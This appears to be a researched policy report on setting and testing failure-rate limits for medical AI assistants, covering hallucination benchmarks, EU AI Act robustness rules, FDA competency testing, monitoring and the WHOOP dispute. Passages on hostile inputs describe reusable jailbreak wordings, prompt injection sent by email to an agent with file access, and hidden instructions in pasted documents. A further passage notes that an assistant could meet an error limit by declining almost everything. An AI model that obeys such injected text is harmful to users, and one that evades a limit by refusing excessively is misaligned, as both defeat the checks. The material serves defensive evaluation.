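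All this depends on how well the model can estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by setting several thresholds and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is wrong at each one. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar tool in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, a curve that relates a model's error rate to the share of questions it answers. They don't set a maximum error rate for any level of autonomy, but they want tests of software that supports medical decisions to cover both its accuracy and how readily it answers. Each tier should require tests of both, because otherwise a developer could meet the error limit by having the assistant decline almost everything.

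Declining can also do harm. The rule gives "I don't know" a score of zero, but someone with chest pain who gets no answer may stay at home. If declining loses *a* points, the threshold becomes (k − *a*)/(1 + k). With k = 99 and *a* = 9, it falls from 0.99 to 0.90. An assistant that is unsure about chest pain should ask about the most dangerous symptoms or send the person to get help, as a cautious nurse would on the telephone.

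### How often leading models guess

Most tests give models no reason to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark every answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model always does at least as well by guessing.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes its factual questions, which cover fields such as health, law and software engineering. The firm defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 100% gives a wrong answer every time it doesn't have the right one.

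OpenAI's models had high rates in autumn 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for an earlier model. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. Google's models guessed much less, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

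These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not failure rates. We can work out the failure rates of two models using the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
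|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | about 4.6% | about 22% |
| Partial answers and refusals | about 37% | about 10% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | about 18 | about −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers, but about a quarter of the clear answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap between them is small with a penalty of 1 and very large with a penalty of 9. A buyer might reasonably prefer Claude Fable 5.1 for trivia, but should be much more worried by its wrong answers when choosing a model for drug doses. Both models were wrong too often to meet a threshold of 0.99.

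The comparison is a little unfair because the benchmark's scoring corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Either model might have declined more often if its instructions had set a higher threshold. The questions are also hard tests of recall, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often these models would mishandle a question about chest pain. They do show that the most knowledgeable model isn't necessarily the best for an upper tier.

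### Why hostile inputs need a separate requirement

The formula for tolerable failures assumes that people run into failures by chance, but an attacker looks for them on purpose. If an assistant fails at random on one question in 3,650, a person who tries 10,000 different questions has about a 94% chance of finding at least one failure. Real attackers do better than chance because they learn from each attempt.

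An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it and share it. The assistant's average failure rate may still be 0.00027, but the rate for that wording could be close to 100%. The number of harmful answers then depends on how many people learn the wording, not on N or p as the developer measured them.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability from security. Engineers can study reliability in ordinary conditions, where failures come from flaws in the design or the code, but security normally requires an explicit threat model that describes who might attack and how. So the requirement for hostile inputs should name an attacker and a level of effort instead of an average. For example, a developer might have to show that five skilled testers with ordinary user accounts tried for two weeks and couldn't find a reusable way to get instructions for misusing a prescription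 drug. The testers would have to try again after each major update, and the developer would need a deadline for fixing whatever they found.

The tier alone doesn't determine how strict this requirement should be, since some high-stakes functions, such as advice on chest pain, attract few attackers. An agent that reads a company's email and can delete files is a much better target, because an outsider can attack it by emailing it a prompt injection.

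The same is true of narrower medical software. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compare two studies of AI that looks for disease in images. One study took a system that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a system on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and checked whether it could still find signs of tuberculosis in American X-rays. The two systems do similar jobs, but a good result in either study would be no evidence of robustness to the danger examined in the other.

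### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't specify a failure rate. These requirements, like the Act's other high-risk duties, don't apply yet, and they will cover a general-purpose assistant only if it counts as a high-risk system.

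Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find several problems with the Act's wording. One paragraph requires an appropriate level of robustness, but another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider could reasonably ask which standard it has to meet. They conclude that the second phrase defines the first, so the appropriate level is the highest possible.

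Other parts of the Act soften that requirement, which sounds like a single strict standard for every high-risk system, whether it ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients. Providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, but they may balance the requirements against each other and leave some risk if it is acceptable. The Act doesn't define acceptable risk, and H makes that judgement explicit.

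Article 15 also separates accidental faults, which it treats as a matter of robustness, from deliberate attacks, which it treats as cybersecurity. A system must be as resilient as possible to faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard. They suggest it is lower because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over outsiders, and because nobody can anticipate every attack or guarantee complete protection against a known one. This is a sensible limit on blame but would be a poor guide to testing, because the functions that attract the most determined attackers may need more protection from them than from ordinary faults.

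Two other gaps affect any attempt to quantify robustness. Researchers often measure it as the drop in accuracy between normal and altered inputs, so how robust a system looks can depend on which accuracy measure the provider picks. The Act also doesn't define consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variation over time could count, but how much variation is acceptable depends on the context. They want technical standards and guidelines from the European Commission to settle both points.

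### The state of the European standards

In EU product law, legislation sets general requirements and technical standards supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among ten areas in which the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act.

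Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general standard is enough. They argue that a claim of robustness is incomplete until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For a filter that chooses videos for children, for example, blocking some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through, so testers should mainly check whether harmful videos get past it.

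Under their proposal, a general standard would define shared terms and principles, and a standard for each field would list the disturbances that matter there. A public repository would list recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new ones without waiting for the next edition of a standard. They say providers should tolerate smaller drops in performance where the risk is higher, which is the principle behind tiers, but they don't propose figures.

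The standards missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on drafts that had passed their enquiry, the stage at which national members comment on them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

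| Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Draft listed for January 2027 |

The date for the quality management standard comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The standard covers how a company runs its processes, so a provider can follow it without knowing how robust its product has to be. The entries for logging and cybersecurity come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *prEN 18282*.

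The robustness entry is the least certain. It comes from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's national standards body. The page titles the draft "Accuracy and robustness" but describes its subject as transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate fourth part of the same series. The committee seems to have changed how it divided the subjects. For now, providers have no harmonised standard for how robust a high-risk system must be.

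A standard for every sector could contain the formula and require each provider to publish the values it used. It couldn't sensibly set one failure rate, because H, N and s differ too much between a triage system and software that ranks job applicants. A standard for health could then supply estimates of s for common functions, based on incident reports and follow-up studies. Legislators or a public regulator should set H, because engineers have no special authority to decide how many serious injuries a year are acceptable. So far the EU has let each provider judge what is appropriate.

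## Testing before and after release

If the upper tier allows one failure in 3,650 questions, the developer needs evidence that the assistant meets that limit before people rely on it. The easiest way to get that evidence is to run the assistant on a set of test questions, but the set has to be larger than most people would guess.

### How many tests a limit requires

Suppose an assistant answers n test questions without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

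(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an assistant answers n test questions without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, where 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. Passing 300 questions without a failure therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If the assistant fails once or twice, the developer needs more tests to support the same claim.

| Limit on the failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
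|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 3,650 (about 0.027%) | 10,950 | 17,300 | 23,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

The smallest test, which allows no failures, can reject good systems. An assistant that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing it, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. Developers should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few failures. They should fix its size and pass mark in advance, because otherwise they can keep adding questions until the system passes. Hall Render reports that the FDA takes the same approach, with manufacturers specifying the scope, scoring and acceptance criteria before they start.

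A clinician who takes two minutes to mark each answer would need 365 hours for 10,950 answers. Developers would like to have another language model judge most of them. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect that judge to be as independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer as a human expert would be. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it creates about 110 false alarms, which clinicians can recheck in an afternoon. Missed failures are a bigger problem. If the judge misses half of them, the developer needs twice as many tests, but can't detect this from the results alone without having clinicians mark a sample of the answers that the judge passed.

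### Why ten phrasings are not ten tests

The 3/n rule assumes independent tests, and paraphrases of one case aren't independent. If an assistant doesn't know that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack, it will probably get the case wrong however the patient words it. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective number of tests = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of prompts, m is the number of phrasings per case and ρ is the correlation between results on the same case. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second phrasing fails given that the first one did. With 300 cases, ten phrasings each and a correlation of 0.5:

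3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545

If the system passes all 3,000 of these prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.55%, not 0.1%. Adding more phrasings hardly helps. A hundred per case would mean 30,000 prompts but an effective total of only 594, and the effective total could never exceed 600 however many phrasings were added. Testing 3,000 different cases once each would give an effective total of 3,000. New cases are therefore far more useful than new phrasings for establishing a failure rate, though varying the phrasing is still the best way to find out which phrasings cause failures.

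The correction is only approximate for rare failures. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because there are none to compare, and has to use earlier tests that the model sometimes failed. Repeated runs of one prompt and successive turns of one conversation are also dependent. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 dependent observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

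### What a single try hides

Most published scores come from asking each question once. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models scored roughly ten points lower when they had to be right every time, and Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text, so the developer of an assistant that looks at photographs of rashes or medicine labels can't count on fixing misread pictures by letting the model think for longer.

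Consistency has improved much less than accuracy, so a developer who switches to a more accurate model can't assume it is also more consistent. Repeating and rewording each task, as Rabanser and colleagues did, requires few resources and would give the developer a first estimate of ρ.

### Whose queries the test represents

Even a large test can mislead if its questions differ from the ones people ask. Zhao separates two purposes of testing that developers often mix up. Debug testing is meant to find faults, so it favours hard and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so its questions have to resemble those of real users. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving examination.

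An old study of nine large IBM software products shows why the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, an AI developer could fix a hundred rare jailbreaks and barely change the answers that people with chest pain receive.

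One set of tests can serve both purposes if the developer reweights the results. Suppose an assistant answers 5,000 chest pain questions with typical symptoms and fails one, then answers 5,000 with unusual symptoms and fails seven. The raw failure rate is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. Among users of whom 10% have unusual symptoms, the estimate is:

0.9 × 1/5,000 + 0.1 × 7/5,000 = 0.032%

At a clinic where 30% of patients have unusual symptoms, the same results give a failure rate of 0.056%. All three figures are correct, but only the weighted ones estimate how often a particular group of users will see failures. Those estimates are rough because they are based on only eight failures, and the developer needs some idea of how common unusual symptoms are in that group to calculate them.

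That idea usually comes from logs, which leave out everyone who doesn't yet use the product. They will include few people who write in a second language or who gave up on an early version they found useless. Zhao's article is a research proposal, and nobody has yet validated its full method on a running service. But developers can easily meet its basic requirement today by stating which users and which mix of questions a published failure rate applies to.

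### The FDA's competency approach

Regulators face the same difficulty when they review a generative AI device, because it has too many possible inputs for ordinary testing. The FDA's discussion paper borrows from the way medicine assesses its staff. Medical students sit examinations, practise under supervision and are reassessed later, rather than being tested on every patient they might meet. The agency is considering a similar sequence for devices, with benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation and then monitoring after release.

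Benchmarking means running a large number of non-clinical tests on the finished product. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a manufacturer would select according to the device's use and risk:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | S.1 Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | S.2 Staying in scope | Yielding to attacks or pressure, drifting off the approved task, refusing too much |
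| Safety | S.3 Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | E.1 Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | E.2 Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | E.3 Working with numbers | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, unit errors, accepting implausible values |
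| Clinical proficiency | E.4 Communication | Language the patient can't follow, coercive wording, encouraging blind trust |
| Generalisability | R.1 Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Answers that change with repetition, wording, order or length |
| Generalisability | R.2 Subgroup performance | Worse results for some dialects, accents or literacy levels |
| Agentic | A.1 Agentic competencies | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without approval |

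To test R.1 on chest pain, a developer might ask the same question five times, reword it, and move the crucial symptom from the first sentence to the last. They might also ask the question after 20 turns about something else, since models can lose track of details in long conversations. If a patient mentions at the start that they take a blood thinner, the advice should still account for it an hour later.

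S.2 covers people who push the device outside its approved task, on purpose or by accident. A tester might attempt a prompt injection by pasting in a hospital letter with a hidden instruction. S.2 also covers emotional manipulation, such as when someone who can't afford an ambulance begs the assistant to say that their symptoms are only heartburn. A safe device has to stick to its assessment and keep helping the person.

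R.1 excludes hostile inputs (S.2), differences between groups of patients (R.2), and some strange inputs, such as an impossible blood pressure (E.3).

Innolitics gives the fullest account of the ten elements. The law firms confirm the outline but don't name each element. Arnold & Porter lists clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviour, communication and generalisability, plus planning and execution for agents, and Hall Render's list is much the same. Neither firm contradicts the table. Innolitics sells benchmark design and FDA applications, so it has an interest in the outcome, and its descriptions of the paper deserve more trust than its opinions about what manufacturers should have to prove.

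The FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could run some of the tests and maintain the question sets. A shared examination would let reviewers compare products, but if the questions are public, models may have trained on them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, because a general certificate could lead people to think a device has humanlike ability. Testing by task seems right for tiers, which also apply to one function at a time. But the ten elements already break competence into testable parts, so the disagreement may be mostly about the word.

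### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results don't guarantee that a device will help real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics, Hall Render and Lenz all list the same five forms of confirmation. The ranking by rigour comes from Innolitics. The table's right-hand column applies each form to an assistant that advises on chest pain.

| Form, from least to most rigorous | What happens | What it could miss |
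|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers messages from past patients | How patients would have replied to its questions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs alongside live care, but its output stays hidden | Whether people would follow the advice |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Real panic, and symptoms that nobody scripted |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases | Mistakes that the clinicians would make too |
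| Prospective study | Researchers follow people who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |

Shadow deployment works better for testing an AI that reads scans than for testing a chatbot. A scan is the same whoever reads it, but a patient's next message depends on the last reply. If a nurse asks about breathlessness when the chatbot running in shadow would have asked about jaw pain, nobody learns how the patient would have answered the chatbot. The Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow evidence would be sufficient.

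A trial with real users shows what the easier tests can miss. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each of 1,298 people one of ten medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

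| | Models working alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had most of the knowledge, but much of it didn't come through in their conversations with users. A developer who had tested only the models would have reported 94.9% and missed this problem. Standard medical benchmarks and tests with simulated patients didn't predict these failures either. The models date from spring 2024, and current ones may be much better at asking follow-up questions. The trial also used only ten scenarios, too few to estimate how often a chatbot mishandles any particular emergency.

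Even a good trial can't establish a low failure rate. If 1,000 patients use the assistant without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.3%, eleven times the upper-tier limit. Trials are better for checking whether the failure rates measured on the benchmark carry over to real people.

### How much evidence each tier would need

The FDA hasn't said how much of this a device would need in each region of its two-axis grid, and it has asked the public how to choose sample sizes and endpoints. Lenz considers it a more basic omission that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose output varies, since manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from such written requirements.

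The FDA has suggested comparing AI devices with clinicians. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two possible benchmarks, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that, depending on a device's purpose, the FDA might assess the device alone or working with a clinician. The agency has also not decided whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists.

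Comparing an assistant with clinicians and holding it to a fixed limit can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the median clinician mishandles one chest pain question in 100. An assistant with the same error rate passes the comparison, but if it answers 10,000 upper-tier questions a day, it gives 100 unacceptable answers a day, and by the earlier estimate about one of those causes serious harm. But a limit of 1 in 3,650 could keep out an assistant far better than the care some people can get. The comparison is useful for deciding whether a device does more good than harm, but it shouldn't replace the limit, because no single clinician advises 10,000 people a day.

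In the earlier example, the lower tier's limit of about 1 in 360 requires roughly 1,080 independent tests without a failure, and the upper tier's limit requires 10,950. Retrospective evaluation might then be enough confirmation for rashes. For chest pain, a developer should add tests with actors and then a prospective study, since the main danger is how a frightened person reads the answer. These numbers apply to each function with its own limit, so a developer with 20 upper-tier functions would need about 219,000 tests. That is feasible if software does most of the marking, but clinicians would need more than 7,000 hours to mark them all.

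### Trading proof beforehand for monitoring afterwards

Because testing can't cover everything, the FDA asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring: manufacturers could rerun the benchmark at intervals, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and software could monitor performance for drift. Hall Render reports that the FDA is also asking about AI supervisors, which would also need testing.

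Innolitics proposed this trade to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024 and is still its strongest advocate. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a young company. Monitoring, it says, continues for as long as the product is on sale and finds failures that nobody thought to test for. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article, adds that doctors are still checked after they pass an initial assessment.

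Medical research offers some support for the complaint about snapshots. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% were randomised, controlled or prospective studies. The average age of the newest model named in a study, measured at publication, grew from about four months to 18. In the median randomised trial, that model was 21 months old, about the same age as GPT-4o when Bean and colleagues published.

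Slow trials aren't the main reason that tested models lag behind current ones. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs, although this group included only 22 trials. Half of the trials didn't specify which version they had tested. Researchers could close part of the gap by choosing newer models, or by designing trials that let them replace the model partway through.

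The argument against the trade is that monitoring detects failures only after they happen. Suppose the FDA accepts 600 clean tests for a chest pain function, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5%, and the true rate is that high. With 10,000 questions a day, the assistant gives 50 unacceptable answers daily and causes serious harm about once every two days. Clinicians who review 100 answers a day will see roughly seven failures in two weeks. That rate is far above the limit, so they can stop the release, but by then about seven people have suffered serious harm, when the allowance for the whole year was ten.

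A staged release would give the same information with much less harm. If the developer first opens the function to a group that asks 100 questions a day, and clinicians read every answer, it would still see about seven failures in two weeks, but the expected number of serious harms would fall from seven to 0.07. The FDA could therefore accept more uncertainty if the manufacturer both monitors the function and limits the number of users until the evidence arrives. Without such a limit, the manufacturer gets most of the savings by exposing the public to most of the risk.

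Sampling is also slow to detect a gradual decline. At the upper-tier limit, reviewers who read 100 answers a day will find about ten failures a year. If the failure rate doubles, they will find about 20, but in the first month they would expect about 1.6 failures instead of 0.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Rerunning the benchmark detects a decline sooner because the developer can compare old and new answers to the same questions. Reviewers can also read more of the conversations that look risky, as long as they reweight the results afterwards.

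The FDA may not be able to do its part in monitoring devices after release. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, notes that the agency has described its authority over this kind of surveillance as limited and its resources as inadequate. Lenz says that earlier guidance already allowed data gathered after release to fill certain gaps, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Generative AI also has no track record to judge by. The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device, though Innolitics would count UpDoc as one.

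### Updates and pre-agreed change plans

An AI product can change several times a year, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering controls ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before the change goes live. The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) falls between these two. The manufacturer describes certain future changes in its original application and, once the FDA approves the plan, can make them without applying again. Covington says the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

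These plans work well for predictable changes, such as retraining a scan reader on more scans. Hall Render doubts that they fit generative AI so easily, because a manufacturer can't describe next year's model in advance. But it can describe the test that the model must pass. A plan for chest pain advice could allow a new model if it passes 10,950 fresh test questions, stays within the limit for every group of patients and keeps the same intended use. Any other change would need a new application. The questions must be fresh because the new model may have trained on the old ones. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists such contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks.

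Many products send each question to a model run by another company, which may update the model without notice. The FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect such updates. Innolitics suggests rerunning a test every night. A nightly test of 300 questions has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure if the failure rate jumps to 1%. If the rate only doubles from 1 in 3,650, the chance is about 15%, compared with 8% on a normal night. A small nightly test can therefore catch a serious breakdown but not a modest decline. Contracts protect better against small changes, because a manufacturer can insist on a fixed version, advance notice of updates and enough time to run the full benchmark before switching.

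The voluntary master files that the FDA is considering could help here. According to Innolitics, a model's file could cover the availability of audit logs and commitments to announce updates. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information. And because the file goes to the FDA in confidence, a manufacturer still needs a contract with the supplier to learn about an update in time.

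### Who should do the monitoring

Almost everyone who comments on monitoring supports it, but most want someone else to do it. The FDA received more than 100 responses when it asked in 2025 how to track AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers wanted to rely on existing quality rules rather than new requirements. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which don't change by themselves, might need no monitoring. But a locked model can fail more often when its users change. In the example of the clinic for older patients, the failure rate roughly doubled without any change to the software.

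Hospitals and surgeons said that monitoring was the manufacturers' job. The American Hospital Association pointed out that small rural hospitals may lack the staff for it, and that opaque models make faults hard for any hospital to find. It also suggested that detailed monitoring plans could make clearance quicker, according to the trade magazine 24x7. In response to the 2026 discussion paper, provider groups again argued that manufacturers should be responsible, saying that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

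Patients asked for monitoring that records what they experience. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, gave the examples of extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress, which rarely appear in formal reports. A clinician reading a transcript can see that the assistant told someone to go to hospital, but not that the person spent nine hours there unnecessarily.

For a public assistant, the duty has to start with the developer, because people use the product without going through a hospital and only the developer has the conversations. But developers have an obvious reason not to look too hard for failures. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to keep their products working well but that in her experience this doesn't always happen. So clinicians the developer didn't choose should review the samples, and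 the developer should have to publish the failure rates they find. Hospitals can report what only they know, such as which patients arrived late after an assistant told them to wait. The FDA would need the power to act on those reports, and Lenz thinks some of the agency's ideas for oversight after release may require new legal authority.

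## Settling disputes over the class

The upper tier in the earlier example requires about ten times as many test questions as the lower one, so a developer has good reason to contest a rating it thinks is wrong. Users may also want to contest a rating if a function that harmed them was in the lower tier. Such disputes have arisen in medical device law for decades, with mixed results.

### Three disputes and three procedures

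Device companies and regulators argue about whether the law covers a product, which class it belongs in, and whether a whole device type should move to another class.

| Dispute | US procedure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product a regulated device? | Request for information under section 513(g), or a warning letter if the FDA objects to a product already on sale | The manufacturer at first, then the FDA, and a court if the company resists enforcement |
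| Which class does it belong in? | Section 513(g) request for a known type, De Novo request for a new one | The FDA |
| Should the type's class change? | Reclassification, which the FDA can start itself or in response to a petition | The FDA, after public comment |

In practice, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its product is a device. When Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personalised wellness recommendations, it said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive.

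A less confident company can use section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to ask the FDA for a written statement of the class and requirements that apply to its product. The FDA has 60 days to reply. The reply is the agency's opinion of the product as the company described it, and doesn't formally classify the product or authorize its sale. At a March 2026 town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff suggested this route to software companies that want to know whether they are making a device. They also suggested a Q-Submission, which is a request for agency feedback.

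A new kind of device goes into Class III by default, and the company can use a De Novo request to argue for a lower class. The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide, though the agency often takes longer.

Reclassification changes the rules for every product of a type, so it involves more people. The FDA publishes a proposed order with its reasons, takes public comments and usually consults a panel of outside experts before making the order final. Competitors, doctors and patients can take part. The other procedures are mostly private exchanges between the company and the FDA until the agency decides.

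### The WHOOP case

WHOOP sells a fitness band. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* explains that the estimate comes from light-sensor readings during sleep, combined with heart rate, recovery data and demographic information. WHOOP regarded the feature as a wellness product and didn't ask for clearance. After two meetings in May, it told the FDA it would keep selling the feature.

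The dispute was about whether the feature was a device. If it was, its class was fairly clear, because blood pressure monitors are already Class II devices.

The FDA argued in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. On this view, anything that estimates blood pressure is intended for diagnosis, whatever its maker says. The FDA also pointed out that WHOOP had advertised "medical-grade" insights, told users that higher blood pressure might be a sign of poor sleep, and displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge. The agency concluded that disclaimers couldn't outweigh this evidence, and said that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

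The FDA added that the feature would be too risky for its wellness policy even if the feature's purpose were acceptable. A person with hypertension might get a falsely low reading and stop worrying. If a doctor then measured a high value, both might blame it on nerves about the visit. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the patient might go untreated until a stroke or heart attack.

WHOOP replied that it didn't intend the feature to diagnose or treat any disease, so the feature didn't meet the legal definition of a device. It also relied on a 2016 law that excludes software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from that definition if it is unrelated to disease. In public, WHOOP compared the feature to tracking breathing rate, which is common in fitness bands.

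Some outside lawyers thought the FDA's main argument conflicted with how the agency treats blood oxygen monitors. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) notes that the FDA has separate product codes for monitors used in sport, aviation and wellness, but the same monitor needs 510(k) clearance if its maker intends it for a hospital. Low oxygen is also closely associated with disease, and a wrong oxygen reading can also be dangerous, yet the FDA had let the maker's claims decide whether a monitor needed clearance.

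Karow (2026), a medical technology consultant, agrees in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the FDA's argument went too far, since under it bathroom scales would count as devices for diagnosing obesity. But Karow also finds weaknesses in WHOOP's position. Users had to calibrate the feature with a blood pressure cuff, which is a medical device. WHOOP also sold it only in the highest subscription tier, alongside features that the FDA had cleared. Meanwhile, Aktiia and Apple obtained clearance for their own blood pressure and hypertension features.

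### How the WHOOP case ended

The FDA repeated its position in a public safety notice in 2025 and then abandoned it in new wellness guidance on January 6, 2026, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) recounts. Roberts and Deoras (2026), in *Refresh on General Wellness*, a slide presentation by FDA staff, set out the conditions. A product that estimates blood pressure, oxygen or glucose can now count as a wellness product if it:

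- stays outside the body and uses technology that is safe without special controls
- has no purpose beyond wellness, such as managing a disease or replacing an authorised device
- doesn't prompt the user to take a specific clinical action
- shows values like those doctors use only if they have been validated, which the manufacturer can do with its own tests.

Such a product can suggest that the user see a health professional when a reading is outside the range for wellness use, but it can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) predict that people will be confused if a product tells them to seek medical advice without telling them why. They also doubt that manufacturers will know how to set a wellness range that differs from the clinical one.

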